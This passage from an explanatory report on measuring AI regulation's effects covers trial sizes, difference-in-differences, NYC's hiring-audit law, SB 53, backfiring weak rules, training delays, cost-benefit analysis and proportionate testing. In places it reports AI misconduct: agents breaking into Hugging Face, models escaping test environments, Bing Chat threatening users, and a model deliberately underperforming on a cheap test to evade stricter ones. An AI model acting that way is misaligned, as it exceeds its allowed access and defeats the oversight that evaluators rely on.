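Here p₁ is the risk without the rule and p₂ is the risk with it. The table applies the formula to three invented cases, two of which use baseline risks from earlier examples.

| Outcome | Risk without the rule | Relative reduction | Needed in each group |
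|---|---|---|---|
| Bad chatbot response to a user in crisis | 20% per conversation | 20% | 1,400 conversations |
| Serious harm from an AI product | 1 in 2,000 per year | 40% | 157,000 deployment-years |
| Catastrophe from a frontier developer | 1 in 800 per year | 16% | 450,000 developer-years |

The last trial would take 90,000 years with ten frontier developers, five in each group. Even the estimate for the second trial is optimistic, because it treats products that share a model as independent.

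Testing a safeguard is easier than testing a law that promotes it. An AI company could switch a new safeguard on for a random half of its users and have an answer within days, although it would need a good reason to withhold a promising safeguard from people in crisis. The result would show how well the safeguard works where a company uses it, but not how many companies a law would persuade to adopt it or how many users would move to a chatbot without it.

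Regulators could also randomize enforcement. A city with thousands of covered employers could send warning letters to half of them, chosen at random, and count how many in each group then complied. The comparison would measure the letters' effect on compliance, which is only an early step between regulatory activity and a change in harm.

### Comparing years and places

A before-and-after comparison takes little effort, but it can't separate the rule's effect from everything else that changed, such as the model updates that improved ChatGPT's responses to suicidal users in 2025. SB 53 also lacks a baseline of equivalent earlier reports, because the law itself created California's duty to report critical safety incidents.

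A comparison group in another place can remove changes that would have happened anyway. The method is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (after - before, where the rule applies) - (after - before, where it does not)

Suppose California and Texas each have 10 harms per million users. California adopts a rule and its rate falls to 6, while better models lower the rate in Texas to 8. The estimated effect is (6 - 10) - (8 - 10), or 2 fewer harms per million users. This estimate is correct if California would have followed the same trend as Texas without the rule, and if the rule had no effect in Texas.

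Frontier AI breaks the second condition. If a developer makes its model safer to satisfy California, it will probably sell the safer model in Texas too. Both rates then fall to 6, and the method estimates an effect of zero even though the rule prevented 2 harms per million in each state. The more a rule reduces harm in the comparison state, the more this method underestimates its effect.

Places without a rule are also becoming harder to find. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, with laws in California, New York and Illinois and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Differences in release dates offer a limited alternative. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (Lidiard, Vereschak and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies have sometimes released new models late in Europe or not at all. But a comparison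 based on those delays would mostly measure the effect of not having the model, not whether a rule made the model safer.

Geographic comparisons can work when a rule is sudden and local and the outcome being measured occurs often. At the end of March 2023, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the data protection authority. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the hourly coding output of more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered, while Italians increased their use of tools that bypass internet blocks. The study detected this displacement, which analysts of AI rules usually have to guess at, but did not measure any harm the ban prevented.

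Evaluators could compare companies just above and just below a legal revenue threshold, such as California's $500 million. Companies at $490 million and $510 million should be similar apart from their legal obligations. The comparison requires dozens of companies near the threshold, but there are not dozens of frontier developers in total.

### New York City's hiring law

The best-studied AI rule is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify applicants. The city began enforcing it in July 2023.

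For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). These percentages are not compliance rates, because the law lets employers judge whether their software plays a large enough part in decisions to be covered. The share of covered employers that published an audit would be 18% if 100 of the 391 used covered tools, but 100% if only 18 did. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", since a missing report could mean either that the employer broke the law or that the law didn't cover the employer.

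The published audits give little evidence about discrimination. They report an impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. Nearly all the ratios were above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, examined 32 companies that the city department responsible for enforcement had already reviewed. The department had found one case of noncompliance (an apparent violation rate of 3%), while the auditors found at least 17 potential cases (53%). The department relied largely on complaints, but three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached it, so a low number of complaints was not evidence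 that employers were complying.

The student study measured activity and the state audit measured compliance, but neither measured whether employers changed their software or whether fewer applicants suffered discrimination. A stronger study is possible because the law is local, employers are numerous and hiring decisions are frequent. If employers shared the data, researchers could compare selection rates by race and sex in New York with those in nearby cities, before and after July 2023. National employers that use the same software everywhere would still make the comparison less clear.

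### What companies promised the White House

Sixteen AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024 on matters such as security testing and labelling AI-generated content. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

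These scores measure disclosed compliance. A company that has excellent security but publishes nothing about it scores zero, and companies have some reason to keep quiet about security. The study also has no scores for the same companies before they signed, or for similar companies that never signed, so a score of 52% could mean that the commitments changed a great deal or nothing.

### SB 53's first year

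Nobody has yet published an estimate of SB 53's effect. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie guide from November 2026, treats some basic choices as still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how the state should sort information about incidents. Those choices concern activity and compliance, the first two links of the chain. They also affect measurement, since calculating a compliance rate requires an agreed list of covered companies.

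Critics of the law have mostly judged its text. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compared the statute with a set of governance principles and concluded that it provides "disclosure of intentions" rather than verified compliance. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made a similar complaint in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Both papers give good reasons to distrust a high compliance figure, but they can't show what companies did because both were published before the law had much of a record.

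The clearest evidence from the first year of California's SB 53 concerns an incident the law missed. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the state said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the law's reporting duties apply only after an injury or a catastrophe. A count of zero critical incidents for that month would have been consistent with the law but badly misleading about what AI systems had done.

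In November, the Governor of California proposed much stronger rules: state-set standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, wider incident reporting, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The announcement justifies them with dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. SB 53 was meant to bring such incidents to light, but it did not require the best-known one to be reported, so it deserves little credit for the evidence.

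The proposals would make evaluation easier by letting independent testers record what a model did before and after a company added a safeguard. Evidence of any change in the model's behaviour would then come from someone other than the company.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

In July 2026, news outlets reported that weak AI regulation can be worse than none (e.g. PYMNTS, *Study Warns Weak AI Rules Can Make Technology Less Safe*, 2026). They were covering a study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences that had circulated earlier as a preprint, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). The study presents a mathematical model without data, and its result is narrower than the headlines. In the model, the danger comes from a weak safety requirement that applies only to deployers, the companies that adapt a general-purpose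 model for a particular use.

In the model, the regulator first announces a minimum level of safety. The developer and the deployer agree how to split the revenue, the developer builds a model with some amount of safety, and the deployer then adds more or walks away. Customers pay more for a safer product, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. In the simplest version:

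developer's profit = developer's share × final safety - (safety the developer adds)²

deployer's profit = deployer's share × final safety - (safety the deployer adds)²

Suppose the developer and the deployer split the revenue equally. Without a rule, each adds 0.25, for a final safety of 0.5, because adding more would cost a company more than its half of the extra revenue. Now suppose the regulator requires deployers to reach 0.49, slightly less than the market already provides. The developer can then add nothing and rely on the deployer to reach the minimum alone.

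| Rule | Safety from developer | Safety from deployer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and deployer 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The deployer accepts this because a tiny profit is better than none. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, by up to a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer would lose more revenue than it saved. A minimum somewhat above 0.5 raises safety. When Laufer and colleagues let the companies renegotiate the split after the rule, safety still ends at 0.49. They also prove that for every fixed split that gives both companies a share, some weak minimum lowers safety.

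The bottom row shows the second finding, that requirements on both companies double safety and raise both companies' profits. The companies could not reach this outcome without a rule to make their promise credible, because once the developer had invested, the deployer would make more money by adding less safety than it had agreed to.

The backfiring result depends on assumptions that fit some harms better than others. Customers must pay for safety, which is plausible for a medical chatbot that gives wrong answers but much less so for a model that helps someone attack strangers. If customers pay nothing for protection against such an attack, the developer in this model adds none and so has nothing to cut. The deployer must also be able to replace whatever safety the developer leaves out. A hospital can add checks to a chatbot's advice, but it can't protect the developer's weights from theft.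 The model also assumes penalties so strict that every company obeys, but the auditors in New York found far less compliance than that.

SB 53 is therefore a poor match for the headlines, since it puts duties on developers and sets no minimum level of safety. New York City's hiring law is a closer match because it regulates employers rather than the vendors that build the software, although it requires an audit rather than a minimum standard of fairness. An evaluator could look for the effect by checking whether vendors cut their own bias testing once the law was in force. If that cut outweighed what employers added, the rule's effectiveness would be negative.

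### What a weak rule might still be worth

The usual argument for light rules relies mainly on their indirect effects. Mandatory publication of safety tests and protection for whistleblowers make it more likely that alarming behaviour becomes public, and a standards body that at first exists only on paper can enforce stricter standards later. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the think tank AEI, Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

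Legislators who pass a weak law may feel that they have dealt with the problem. A law that holds companies to their own frameworks may also encourage them to write frameworks that promise little. And if campaigners would otherwise work on a stronger bill, a weak one takes time away from it.

There is little evidence either way on whether small steps lead to large ones. Psychologists have tested a version of this idea, the "foot-in-the-door" effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a bigger one. *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (Beaman and colleagues, 1983) pooled the experiments and found mixed results, including some in the opposite direction. The experiments tested how individuals respond to requests, so even consistent results would be weak evidence about legislatures.

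California's history fits the hopeful account. The governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, signed SB 53 in 2025 and proposed stronger rules in 2026. But AI systems became much more capable over those two years and began breaking into other companies' computers, and these changes might have led to the same proposals without SB 53. With only one state and no comparison, nobody can separate the two explanations.

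### A simulated market with a regulator

A simulation can provide the missing comparison, because a researcher can run it with and without a rule. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market with six AI developers, a benchmark publisher, news media, a regulator, four types of funder and 51 groups of customers. Over 40 monthly rounds, the developers divide their budgets between research, safety and product work. In some runs language models make the decisions for developers, funders and the regulator, and in others fixed rules do.

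Like a real regulator, the simulated one sees published scores, incidents and news coverage, but not what the models can do or how satisfied customers are. It responds in steps of increasing severity, with a pause between them. In one run, the leading developer suffered a critical incident and lost 36 percentage points of market share in a month. The regulator commissioned an audit five months later, and by the end of the run the developer had recovered to about 68% of the market. Customers punished the developer faster than the regulator did, but one run under invented rules can't show that real customers would do the same.

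In their main experiment, Dave and colleagues kept the regulator's powers the same and compared a market in which every benchmark was public with one in which the publisher kept all the test questions and their weighting private. Secrecy should stop developers from training for the test. It narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks, but widened it on the other three in all ten runs with language models.

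One of the three was a test of clinical reasoning that was supposed to reward mainly medical knowledge. In the simulation, the private version gave somewhat more weight to general reasoning, in which developers had invested heavily. Scores rose, but the models were no more useful to the customers who needed medical knowledge. A rule requiring a minimum score on a private benchmark could fail in the same way, by certifying models for an ability they lacked.

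These results depend partly on numbers the researchers chose, including how the private tests differ from the public ones. When they added a specialist benchmark to the opening set, the clinical test no longer showed the problem in the runs with fixed rules. They describe the simulation as a source of hypotheses and say it does not predict any real market. They also outline how to test transparency mandates such as SB 53, by making developers reveal their budgets or internal test results, and how to test audits of voluntary commitments. Running either test with and without the rule would be more useful to legislators than the benchmark experiment, though the result would still be a hypothesis.

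### Measuring a rule in days gained

Some interventions aim to postpone a danger, so analysts measure how long they postpone it. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effect with its model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days in that model, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

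Anthropic is postponing one training run by six weeks, but this delays dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days because its research continues. Its staff and existing models can keep finding better training methods, so the run that begins in January should produce a better model than it would have in November. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls this build-up of unused improvements an "algorithmic overhang". A delay of 2.5 days is equivalent to slowing progress towards dangerous capabilities by about 6% for six weeks, whereas halting progress completely would have gained the full 42 days.

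Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. The modelled delays are much longer:

| Waiting period for each new model | AI that fully automates AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
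| 60 days (60 to 90 in the middle columns) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The middle columns come from Lifland. The last comes from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), which uses the same group's latest model. A 14-day wait gains more time than a six-week training delay because it applies to every new AI model and slows the loop in which each model helps build the next. Gould and Bostock explain that the gain is still limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

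All of these figures are medians from wide distributions, and they depend on Anthropic doing more than it has promised. The 14-day estimates are for a wait that continues throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has adopted the wait as an experiment. For the longer wait, Lifland generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A delay by one company also gains the world no time if a competitor would have reached the dangerous capability first.

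Converting days of delay into harm prevented requires another assumption. If a capability brings a 1% chance of catastrophe per year once it exists, postponing it by 2.5 days removes about 0.007 percentage points of risk from any fixed period that includes the delay, and postponing it by 126 days removes about 0.35 points. These figures assume that the world is no better prepared when the capability arrives. If people use the time to improve defences, the annual risk afterwards could also fall, which could reduce risk far more than the delay itself.

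Anthropic says it is delaying the training run to improve security and alignment. If six weeks of that work made the next model much harder to steal, the benefit could be large even though dangerous capabilities were delayed by only 2 or 3 days. The AI Futures Project's estimate would not include that benefit. To check for it, an evaluator would have to ask what Anthropic fixed between November and January that it would not otherwise have fixed before training began.

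## The cost of preventing one harm

The cost of preventing one harm is the number needed to regulate multiplied by the average cost of the rule per deployment. In the earlier example, a rule had to cover 12,500 deployments for a year to prevent one serious harm. If the rule costs $100,000 per deployment, preventing each harm costs $1.25 billion. If the harm would have done $1 billion of damage, the rule costs $250 million more than it saves per harm prevented.

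To compare the rule's cost with the deaths it prevents, the analyst needs to put a dollar value on those deaths. US agencies use the **value of a statistical life**, which is the total that a large group would pay for small reductions in their own risk that add up to one death fewer on average. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, the value is $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives that figure for analyses in 2025 dollars, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At $14.2 million each, 50 deaths come to $710 million. The rule costs $25 million per life saved, so it fails this comparison by a wider margin.

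The $100,000 has to be an average over every deployment the rule covers, including those by companies that ignore it. Only half the companies in the example comply. If each of them spends $100,000 and the others spend nothing, the average is $50,000. Preventing one harm then costs $625 million, and the rule passes both comparisons.

### How the verdict depends on risk and severity

With the average cost back at $100,000, the verdict changes with p, the baseline risk per deployment per year:

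| Baseline risk | Number needed to regulate | Cost per harm prevented | Worth it to prevent $1 billion of damage? | Worth it to prevent 50 deaths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 1,250 | $125 million | Yes | Yes |
| 1 in 2,000 | 12,500 | $1.25 billion | No | No |
| 1 in 20,000 | 125,000 | $12.5 billion | No | No |

A committee that considers the top and bottom rows equally likely should adopt the rule, because the rule costs only about $250 million per harm prevented at the average of the two risks.

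But risk and severity aren't independent. With 100,000 deployments, a risk of 1 in 2,000 means 50 harms a year, and nobody expects AI to cause 50 disasters a year that cost $1 billion each. Harms that common would have to be much smaller. If each cost $10 million, the rule would be worth at most $800 per deployment. If the industry instead caused one billion-dollar disaster every ten years, the risk would be 1 in a million per deployment each year, and the rule would be worth at most $160 per deployment, or $16 million a year in total. That's very little to split among 100,000 companies, but if ten model developers could provide the same protection, each could spend up to $1.6 million a year on it.

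### Break-even analysis

When nobody knows p, an analyst can ask how large it would have to be for the rule to pay. This is **break-even analysis**. With e for the rule's effectiveness, a for compliance and d for displacement, as before:

break-even p = cost per deployment / (cost of one harm × e × a × (1 - d))

In the example, the rule breaks even at a risk of 1 in 1,600 if the harm is $1 billion of damage, and at about 1 in 1,140 if it is 50 deaths. The committee then only has to decide whether the risk is above or below the break-even level.

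California has published official figures for a real rule. In July 2025 its privacy agency adopted regulations that require some businesses to audit their cybersecurity, assess risks to privacy, and let people opt out of certain automated decisions. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* estimates that the regulations cover 52,326 businesses and will cost $4.8 billion over ten years. That is about $9,200 per business per year. (The agency also gives a "typical" business ongoing costs of $20,431 a year. If all of them paid that, the total would be $10.7 billion, so either most businesses pay less or one of the figures is wrong.)

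Suppose the harm is a data breach that costs $1 million, and the regulations prevent 16% of breaches after accounting for compliance and displacement, as in the invented example. The regulations break even if about 1 in 17 businesses would otherwise suffer such a breach each year. If each breach costs $10 million, they break even at about 1 in 170.

The agency claims far more than that, estimating benefits of $282 billion over ten years, so the regulations would pay for themselves if 1.7% of those benefits were real. But the claimed benefits grow about 69% a year, from $1.0 billion in 2028 to $111 billion in 2037, and the final year supplies 39% of the total. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) had estimated almost $190 billion for a stricter version. The total rose after the agency weakened the rule, apparently because the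 ten-year window moved from 2027–2036 to 2028–2037, which dropped a year worth $1.5 billion and added one worth $111 billion.

Critics disputed both the costs and the benefits estimated in the 2024 assessment. The consultancy CMC (2024) argued that the assessment's wage assumptions were too low and that raising them by 30% would add more than $1 billion to the cost. The business group CalChamber (2025) alleged an arithmetic error in the estimate of cybercrime losses and said the literature did not support the assumed savings from audits. The California Department of Finance (2024) generally agreed with the method, with some exceptions.

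If benefits stayed at their 2028 level, they would total $10 billion, twice the final cost estimate. They would therefore exceed costs even with a $1 billion error in wages and none of the implausible growth, but not if the agency also overestimated the first year's benefits by more than a factor of two. An error in the baseline losses could cause an overestimate that large, so that complaint matters most.

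According to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the California Privacy Protection Agency reduced the estimated hours, and so the estimated cost, of each audit partly because existing law already requires businesses to have reasonable security. If businesses already have that security, the audits will also prevent fewer crimes.

None of the $282 billion comes from the rules on automated decisions. The agency counted only reductions in cybercrime and described the benefits to consumers, such as less discrimination, without putting a dollar value on them. Break-even analysis is most useful when such estimates are missing. In 2024 the agency estimated that the automated-decision rules would cost $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million a year afterwards. If a wrongful decision costs its victim $5,000 (an invented figure), the rules would have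 to prevent 25,000 to 50,000 of them a year to cover the ongoing cost, which is less than one per business covered.

For general-purpose models, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that the strictest requirements then under discussion would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model. For a $1 billion model, that is $0.7 million to $13.4 million, so the requirements would break even if they lowered the chance of a $1 billion disaster by 0.07 to 1.34 percentage points. The estimate predates the final Act, and The Future Society used it to argue for stricter rules.

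### Whether regulation itself costs lives

The economist James Broughel argues that any costly rule causes deaths because it leaves people with less money to protect themselves, so they might skip a home security system or live less healthily. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Important question*, he estimates that every $75 million of cost causes about one death. By that estimate, a rule that costs more than this per life saved would kill more people than it saves.

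His example is a rule that costs $1 billion now and saves 50 lives in five years. The cost causes about 13 deaths. He then assumes that $750 million would have been invested at a 7% return, while the amount of lost wealth that causes one death rises by 2% a year, and concludes that the losses cancel out all 50 lives saved after about ten years. On those figures, the lost wealth corresponds to only about 20 deaths after ten years and doesn't reach 50 for roughly 32 years. The calculation also leaves out whatever the 50 survivors would earn and invest in that time.

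Even if $75 million is right, the argument adds little to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The rule in the main example costs $25 million per life saved. It passes Broughel's test, since it causes about 17 deaths and prevents 50, but it fails a cost-benefit test that values a life at $14.2 million. Any rule that passes at $14.2 million will also pass at $75 million. An analyst who counts the $1.25 billion as a cost and then adds the 17 deaths counts the same loss twice.

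Disasters make people poorer too. If every $75 million in losses leads to one death, a $1 billion cyberattack would kill about 13 people through lost income alone, and the benefits of a rule that prevents the attack should include those lives. The mechanism depends on people giving up things that keep them safe, which is plausible when a rule raises the price of food but much less so when it lowers the profits of an AI company with $500 million in revenue.

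Broughel is more convincing when he says that government analysts usually count only compliance spending and ignore what else the money could have done. Delay is probably the most important omission for AI. Suppose a diagnostic system would save 100 lives a year and a rule delays it by six months. The delay would lead to 50 deaths, a loss valued at $710 million that an estimate of audit fees and staff time would not include.

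### How much to spend on preventing a catastrophe

Economists have also asked how much society should spend on reducing the risk of extinction from AI. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) models people who face that risk once, after about ten years. Until then, they choose what share of their income to spend on reducing it.

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
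|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of that risk that spending could ever remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one full year of GDP would remove | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of an average American's remaining life | $10 million, or 180 years of consumption | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |
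| Value placed on future generations | None | None |

In the baseline, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges above. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. It was zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to limit Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

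The baseline inputs do not seem to support the 15.8%. On those inputs, spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and a full year of GDP, about $85,000 per person, would remove half of that, or 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. Even the first dollar, which does the most good, would return about 42 cents, so the best amount to spend would be nothing.

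The discrepancy appears to come from mismatched units. The model measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of income, which overstates the benefits tenfold relative to the costs. With matching units and the other inputs unchanged, 15.8% of GDP would be the right amount to spend on a 10% risk of extinction, not a 1% risk, and any risk below about 2.4% would justify no spending.

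Heavy spending could still be right. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, optimal spending under the corrected model would be about 8% of GDP a year. Even if the risk were 1%, spending 2% to 3% of GDP would be justified if we also cared about one future generation as large as the present one. The right amount also depends on how much risk each dollar removes, which nobody has measured.

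In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) ask what people would pay to eliminate the risk of human extinction from AI. They find that even at a low estimate of the risk, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever. They also calculate that if transformative AI raised economic growth to 30% a year but brought a single, immediate risk of extinction, developing it would be worthwhile only if that risk were at most 0.28%. Both results estimate how much people value safety, but neither shows that it could be achieved at that price.

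### Why US agencies have handled catastrophes badly

US federal agencies must compare costs and benefits before they issue a major rule, but they have rarely done so for catastrophes. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, a paper for the Institute for Law & AI, Phillips-Robins (2022) found no public regulatory assessment in which an agency tried to value preventing a pandemic, a bioterrorist attack or harm from a hostile AI. Some of the climate models the government used left out extreme warming, and the Supreme Court has let agencies round some small, uncertain risks down to zero. Politicians also gain little from preventing a disaster that might not have happened for 50 years.

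The cost of preventing one harm is also hard to calculate because many disasters follow a **fat-tailed** distribution, in which extreme events are far more common than a bell curve predicts. Between 1871 and 2021, the largest monthly rise in the US stock market was 50.3%, while a bell curve fitted to the same data would predict a maximum of about 16%. An agency that estimates risk from ordinary years will miss most of the harm, but including extreme events can produce absurd answers. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that under some common assumptions the expected loss from climate change is infinite, which implies that society should spend nearly all its income on preventing it.

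Very large stakes have a similar effect. Richard Posner's minimum estimate of the cost of human extinction is $600 trillion. Using that estimate, a $1.25 billion rule breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 480,000, a reduction too small for anyone to distinguish from zero.

Some scholars would give up on probabilities here and choose the policy with the least bad worst case, as Tokson does for AI. Phillips-Robins objects that every available policy leaves some chance of the worst case, so the principle can't rank them. The principle would also reject a heart drug that would save thousands of lives if it had a 0.001% chance of a disastrous side effect. Officials who decline to estimate a probability still have to choose a policy, and their choice implies a probability.

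Phillips-Robins makes three proposals:

- The White House should amend Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing regulations, so that agencies quantify catastrophic risks where they can. When the result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss, they should also have to make a convincing case in words.
- Agencies should follow a set of non-binding principles, such as keeping a register of catastrophic risks and not dismissing one merely because its probability falls below an arbitrary cut-off.
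- An executive order should require agencies to report each year on the catastrophic risks in their field and what they propose to do about them.

The second requirement in the first proposal is a sensible safeguard against the Posner problem, because an agency would have to explain how the rule stops a disaster before multiplying by $600 trillion.

The White House adopted a little of this in 2023, when a draft revision of the circular included a footnote on catastrophic risks. The institute (also known as LawAI) asked it to also set a minimum time frame for analysis and not discount irreversible harms. Discounting reduces the value of future benefits by a fixed percentage a year. At 7%, preventing a $1 billion disaster 30 years from now is worth $131 million today, while at 2% it is worth $552 million.

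The revised circular applied to new proposals from March 2024, but the Office of Management and Budget rescinded it in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The circular binds federal agencies, not state legislatures, so it would not have applied to the AI laws in California, New York or Illinois anyway.

### The proportionality test

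European law offers a way to judge a burden without putting a price on the harm. EU measures must be proportionate, and Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, apply that principle to the tests that developers of the most advanced models must run. Several of them work at the European Commission's AI Office, although the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) adds that the paper is not the office's official view. A regulator would ask three questions about a test:

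1. **Is it suitable?** The test must provide enough information about a specific risk. It should resemble real conditions, detect meaningful changes in ability, measure something relevant to the harm, and meet scientific standards.
2. **Is it necessary?** No other test may provide at least as much information for a smaller burden. The burden includes money, staff time, computing power and intrusion into the company's systems.
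3. **Is it balanced?** The burden must not clearly outweigh the value of the information, given how risky the model seems and how large the company is.

Suppose two tests are equally good at detecting whether a model can help with cyberattacks, but one costs $50,000 and the other $200,000. The expensive test fails at the second step, so the regulator can reject it without knowing the probability or cost of an attack. If the expensive test were more informative, both could pass the second step, and the regulator would have to weigh the extra information against the extra cost at the third.

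Mougan and colleagues work through three real tests of whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software:

| Test | Strength | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Points the model to the flawed code, so failure is informative but success is only a weak sign of danger | Lowest |
| BountyBench | Resembles the work of security experts and shows at which stage a model fails | Higher, because several systems must run together |
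| CyberGym | Covers more flaws, and more varied ones, so its results are more reliable | Apparently the highest |

All three pass the second step, because each is the cheapest way to get some level of information. A regulator could start with the cheapest test and require the others only if the model does well or other evidence suggests danger. This saves money on weak models, but a model that deliberately did badly on the first test could avoid the others.

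The third step is more lenient than cost-benefit analysis. A rule that costs $1.25 billion to prevent $1 billion of damage fails that analysis, but a court that asks whether the burden *clearly* outweighs the benefit might well uphold it, especially when the figures are this uncertain. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) argues that proportionality should still involve comparing the cost of a precaution with the risk it removes, and asking whether the risk is large enough to justify the expense at all.

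Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no agreed way to measure how much information a test provides, or to decide when two tests are equally effective. They ask researchers who design tests to publish each test's burden alongside its results, so that regulators could at least rule out tests that are more burdensome and less informative than others. Choosing among the remaining tests will still require a judgment about how much a company should have to spend to find out whether its model is dangerous.

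## How policymakers use and misuse these figures

A legislator who weighs an AI rule's cost against the harm it prevents needs an estimate of that harm, but estimates of the worst harms are poor. Opponents of new rules often conclude that legislators should wait for better estimates.

### Whether to wait for evidence

In 2024 the California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), the stricter forerunner of SB 53. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and hire auditors, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of a mass-casualty attack or a similar disaster. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm from advanced models. Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".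 *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects these and similar statements and argues against them.

There is a good case for waiting to regulate AI, because a rule's costs begin when it takes effect, whereas its benefits depend on a baseline risk that may be uncertain by a factor of 100. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted legislators to go beyond existing regulation only once they understood AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Marginal risk is the right quantity to ask for, because blocking a model doesn't prevent an attack if the attacker can get the same help from a search engine.

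Expert opinion can be a poor substitute for measurement. Experts and skilled forecasters overestimated how much AI would help the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial, so policymakers relying on their prediction would have expected much more benefit from a ban than it would have delivered.

Casper and colleagues reply that evidence has to be actively sought, and that what does become available will be skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on it. Lawyers advise companies against putting dangers in writing, because a plaintiff could use the document in court. A clean record can also reassure people too much. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth launch in 1986. Nine successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate as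 high as 28%.

Casper and colleagues also ask readers to guess the sources of three quotations with the topic removed. One is from a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". Another is from Fred Singer, who in 1990 called the science behind climate action "too uncertain to justify drastic action". The third is from the Lofgren letter.

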